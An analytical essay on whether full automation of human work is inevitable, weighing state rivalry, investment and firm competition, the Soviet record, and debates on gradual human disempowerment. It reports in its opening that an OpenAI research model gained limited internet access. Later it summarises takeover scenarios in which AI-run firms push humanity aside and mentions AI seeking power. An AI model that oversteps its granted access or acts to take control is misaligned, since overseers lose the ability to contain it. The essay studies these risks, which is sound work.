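AI companies have occasionally stopped work without any agreement to do so. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

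These pauses contradict the simplest version of the argument from competition, which holds that no company can stop even briefly. But they lasted days or weeks and involved only OpenAI, which kept selling the models it had already released. A firm can make up for eleven lost days more easily than for a lost year. OpenAI also paused for safety reasons, and used the time to make further training possible.

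On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. If granted, the block would apply to all five competitors. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

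An order against all five companies would let each one stop without losing ground to the other four, which none of them can do alone. It would not bind Chinese laboratories, and investors could move their money to companies that the order did not name. Even a complete halt to new models would leave employers free to automate with the ones already on sale.

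## Whether the pressures add up to an overdetermined outcome

Much of the confidence that full automation is inevitable comes from cases like the lawsuit against the five AI companies, where blocking one pressure would leave the others in place. That confidence is justified only if the remaining pressures would always be enough to bring about full automation.

### The arithmetic of several causes

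Suppose rivalry between states, private investment and competition between firms each have an 80% chance of being enough to bring about full automation alone. Full automation then fails to happen only if all three pressures are too weak. If the three chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so full automation has a 99.2% chance. With one pressure removed, the chance is still 96%.

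These figures are invented, and the result depends on the pressures being independent. Suppose instead that none of the three can bring about full automation unless machines become cheaper than people at every task, and that the chance of this is 70%. If each pressure then has an independent 80% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 99.2%, and the overall chance of full automation is 0.7 × 99.2%, or about 69%. Adding a fourth or fifth pressure could not raise it above 70%.

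| | All three pressures | One removed | Two removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared premise | 99.2% | 96% | 80% |
| One shared premise with a 70% chance | 69% | 67% | 56% |
| Two independent shared premises, each with a 70% chance | 49% | 47% | 39% |

In the middle row, removing a whole pressure lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points, while cutting the chance of the premise from 70% to 50% lowers it by about 20. The number of pressures therefore matters much less than the premises they share, which include at least these:

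- Machines become cheaper than people at every task, counting the cost of installing and supervising them.
- Computing power and energy keep growing until there is enough of both to do all the work.
- Customers accept machines in every service.
- No binding agreement covers all the major economies. Governments that had stopped racing one another could also restrain their firms and investors, so one agreement could weaken all three pressures.

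The four premises overlap, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the conclusion look less likely than it is. For example, machines are unlikely to do every task cheaply unless computing also becomes cheap. The third premise is the weakest, because of services like sport and theatre.

An outcome can also look overdetermined when several pressures push toward it but every one of them is needed. A machine might cost $10 an hour more than the clerk it would replace. A government subsidy takes $4 off the price, and investors who are willing to lose money to win customers take off another $4. The employer would pay $4 extra for fear of losing orders to faster rivals. Together these pressures are worth $12, so the employer buys the machine. If any one of them were missing, the other two would be worth only $8, and the employer would keep the clerk.

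If the machine's extra cost falls to $7, any two of the pressures are enough, and at $3 any one is enough. Once the machine is cheaper than the clerk, the employer needs no reason beyond saving money. Automation can therefore be overdetermined for one task and not for another. It is probably overdetermined for packing, where robots already compete on cost. All the existing pressures together have not made the whole of a welder's job worth automating, so automation is not overdetermined there.

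### How the pressures reinforce and oppose one another

The pressures also reinforce one another. Subsidies and tax deductions attract private capital, AI companies spend some of that capital on lobbying, and revenue from employers who adopt AI pays for the next data centres. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps of this kind, without a sudden takeover by AI. A state might try to protect workers, but the companies replacing them could spend more and more money influencing politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

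Voters are the most obvious check on automation, but Kulveit and colleagues expect their influence to weaken as automation advances. Governments now depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could more easily ignore its citizens, as some oil states do. Even a generous basic income could make this worse, since people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If this is right, workers can win limits on automation more easily now than after most of their jobs have gone. The decline is not automatic, though. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil.

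The pressures push harder together because they reinforce one another, but this also weakens the case for overdetermination, because when one pressure weakens, so do the others. If the United States and China stopped racing, their governments would have less reason to subsidise AI, and investors would expect lower returns. Suppose this cut the chance that each of the two remaining pressures is enough to produce full automation from 80% to 60%. If the two shared no premise, the chance of full automation would then fall to 84%, rather than the 96% it would be without reinforcement.

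The pressures also work against one another. Layoffs reduce other firms' sales and anger voters, and a government that fears unrest may restrain employers, as China's October guidelines allow. Rivalry between states can slow automation directly. When the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, Chinese firms have less computing power to automate with, and American chipmakers lose customers.

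Lobbying by investors does not always speed up automation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) warns that established companies lobby for longer patents and licensing rules that keep newcomers out. He expects this to reduce experimentation, which he considers the source of most breakthroughs.

So far the pressures have reinforced each other more than they have conflicted. Spending on data centres and the use of AI have both grown very quickly, while the conflicts have mostly delayed automation in particular cities and industries.

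### Rivalry without investors or competing firms

The Soviet Union is the closest historical test of whether rivalry between states is enough to bring about full automation. It faced a richer rival and spent heavily on its military, but it had no private investors and almost no firms competing for customers. Its leaders also wanted automation for its own sake. The Communist Party's programme promised to eliminate heavy physical work and later all unskilled labour. *Using Manpower Released Due to Technical Progress*, a Soviet text, explains that the workers freed by these changes would move to other parts of the economy.

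Some civilian industries did automate. Soviet officials claimed that by 1983 at least 80% of the processes in car manufacturing were automated or mechanised, and that automation had recently eliminated about 100,000 jobs there. The CIA, which reported these claims, noted that most of the equipment was fixed machinery for making long runs of identical parts. Even the most modern car plants had been almost ten years behind the West in installing robots.

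The gap was wider across the economy. According to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987), the Soviet Union made 14,000 industrial robots in 1984, but most were simple devices that repeated a preset movement. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions, made up 7% of Soviet machine-tool production, while computer-operated ones made up more than 60% in the West. Soviet operators still connected 45% of long-distance telephone calls.

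Soviet factory managers had good reasons to avoid new machines. They earned bonuses for meeting monthly output targets, so stopping a production line to modernise it put their pay at risk. If the new equipment worked well, planners could raise the next year's target. No rival could take their customers, who had to accept whatever the factory made. Managers often kept old machines as backups, and 10% to 12% of industrial workers did repairs, according to *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988), the Air & Space Forces Association's summary of a report to the US Congress. Computers even increased the demand for data-processing staff.

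Plans to automate management also failed. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* attributes this to a lack of programmers and resistance from senior managers. Official Soviet statistics show that industrial labour productivity growth fell from 6% a year in the early 1970s to 3.1% in the early 1980s.

Rivalry had much more effect on weapons. Soviet designers put new chips into military systems while they were still prototypes, earlier than American designers usually did. By the late 1980s the generals had also accepted Mikhail Gorbachev's plan to modernise civilian industry, even though it took money and managers from them, because they expected future weapons to depend on that industry. This fits Ding's argument that military strength needs a broad industrial base. But by then the Soviet Union had competed with the United States for four decades, and its factories were still far behind.

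The Soviet case is good evidence that rivalry between states does not reliably spread automation through a civilian economy. It is an imperfect test because the Soviet Union lacked pressure from investors and competing firms, and it also had central planning and faced Western export controls. Nor could any country have fully automated with the machines of the 1980s. A defender of inevitability could also point out that the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and that its successors turned to private firms, much as Dafoe's theory predicts. Economic weakness contributed to the breakup, but so did nationalism in the republics and Gorbachev's political reforms.

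A planned economy might do better with AI. Frey argues that central planners could manage standard operations but struggled when technology was uncertain and required exploration. The CIA similarly expected Soviet planning to work better for telephone networks and basic computers than for software. If other countries had already developed reliable AI workers, a planner would only have to copy and install them, and could also replace the reluctant managers.

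### A monopolist, a crash and a world without rivals

Ending competition between firms while keeping private owners would probably change less. AT&T automated with little competition, and the monopolist in the model of excess automation also automates, though less than competing firms do. Soviet factories had no competitors either, but their managers gained little from a smaller wage bill, while AT&T's shareholders could gain from lower costs. The profit motive is an imperfect substitute for competition, because a comfortable monopolist may not want the trouble of reorganising.

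Private investment is harder to replace. After a crash, someone else would have to pay for better models. To match what the four largest American technology companies are spending this year, the US government would have to spend about a tenth of the federal budget, more than twice the share NASA received at the height of the moon programme. A government might spend that much if it feared a rival's lead, but it would have less to fear if the rival's investors had lost their money in the same crash.

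Without rival states, firms would still want to cut costs and investors would still want a return. Most of the push towards automation would remain, but restraint would become much easier. A single world government could require human teachers or drivers without losing factories to a neighbour, just as the Tokugawa could limit the weapons of lords who had nowhere else to go. But it might not want to. Under Plan A, governments that have stopped racing still let most jobs disappear and compensate people instead.

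Full automation looks overdetermined only if machines become much cheaper than people at everything. Profit-seeking owners would then probably automate everything even if there were no rival states or no competing firms, unless a government stopped them. Rivalry between states matters mainly because it discourages governments from stopping them. Machines are still too expensive for many tasks, and while that remains true, removing private investment could delay full automation for decades.

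### Outcomes that nobody chooses

Some writers think removing particular firms or governments would make no difference, because others would take over their part. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the group still arrives, though different people may lead at different times.

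Critch applies the idea to a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than people can. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers. At first they sell people cheap goods, so regulators struggle to prove harm. Later they use up land, water and air that people need, and humanity dies out.

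The second and third versions end the same way as the first. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then attract the companies by relaxing their rules, and grow rapidly, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance.

The stories illustrate how an outcome can survive changes in who does what, but they don't show that it would survive the removal of a pressure. All three depend on competitive pressure to produce, and Critch suggests reducing that pressure to a tolerable level. He also points out that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says the explanation lies in the structure of the market, including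 whether it has monopolies, regulation and unions, all of which societies can change.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, but not as a single story. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to serve ordinary people, who do most of the work and most of the buying. If AI did the work, that need would weaken, even if nobody intended harm. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence, and in the worse one they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI and rules requiring human oversight would mostly buy time, since the more a rule costs, the more companies and countries gain by getting around it.

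Both accounts concern the loss of human control, which goes beyond full automation. Machines could do all the work while people still owned them and decided what they produced, so evidence that people would keep control is not necessarily evidence that they would keep their jobs.

### How strong the selection is

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may eventually do almost none of the work, but doubts that competition would make everyone powerless if AI systems reliably served their owners. An owner could compete by letting AI run a business and still keep the profits. The people in charge of the few states and companies that lead in AI would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, honest AI advisers to warn them, and repeated chances to cooperate. Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a small elite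 than to slip away from everyone.

Davidson asks how much a firm or state would lose by holding back, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate. If keeping people in charge makes a firm shrink by 1% a year relative to its rivals, it is still at 82% of its original relative size after 20 years. At 10% a year, it is down to 12%. A firm shrinking by 1% a year might survive for generations because of a good brand or loyal customers, while one shrinking by 10% would probably have to change or be sold.

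An agreement is also less likely to hold when it has more parties. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two states but only 36% for twenty companies. Governments can force their own companies to comply, which is why Davidson thinks coordination would not be too hard.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that a few dozen people do not really control large institutions. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Kulveit also argued that wealth does not protect people from cultural influence, since anonymous accounts run by people with very little money have affected what Elon Musk believes.

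Another co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Leaders who refused could lose to those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

The example of the king is weaker than it looks, because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought back. As one commenter pointed out, they lost much of it through rebellion, and Charles I was executed. Kulveit's point about institutions is stronger, because a president who wanted to halt automation would need the cooperation of legislators, courts and companies. Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side, in which rival countries cannot agree because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but it still worried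 him less than AI seeking power or people seizing power.

Davidson's objection matters less for full automation than it first appears. If a few leaders can coordinate, they could stop automation, so it is not strictly inevitable. But Davidson expects them to use that ability to keep control of the machines, and thinks that refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake. Leaders who own the machines would have little reason to preserve other people's jobs unless voters or workers forced them to.

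### When people believe automation is inevitable

Belief in inevitability can add to the pressure, but only in some situations. In the earlier table of two firms, automating is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so expectations make no difference. They do matter in the variant where a firm earns only 9 by automating alone. If firm A thinks B will automate with probability q, A can expect 10 − 4q from keeping its workers and 9 − q from automating, so automating is better once q is more than one-third. Two firms that would both rather keep their workers could therefore automate because each had heard that the other was bound to.

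Belief can also affect what people learn. Firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs $60,000, including lost earnings, and raises a worker's pay by $10,000 a year. Over a thirty-year career, the worker would gain $300,000. A student who expects machines to take the job after five years would expect to gain only $50,000, less than the course costs. If many students decide not to enrol for this reason, skilled workers become scarce, their pay rises, and employers have more reason to buy machines.

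The higher pay also attracts new students, which limits the effect. A forecast is unlikely to be self-fulfilling if the machines are not good enough, as with Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

The belief that automation is coming can even hinder it. People who expect to lose their jobs may demand protection beforehand, and Public Citizen's lawsuit uses the AI companies' own warnings against them.

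The claim that automation is inevitable is probably most dangerous to agreements between states. In the earlier repeated game, a government that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's will cheat for a payoff of 12 only if it sees more than a 44% chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway. If the payoff from cheating is 16, a 17% chance is enough. A government whose rival keeps calling automation inevitable could easily put the risk that high.
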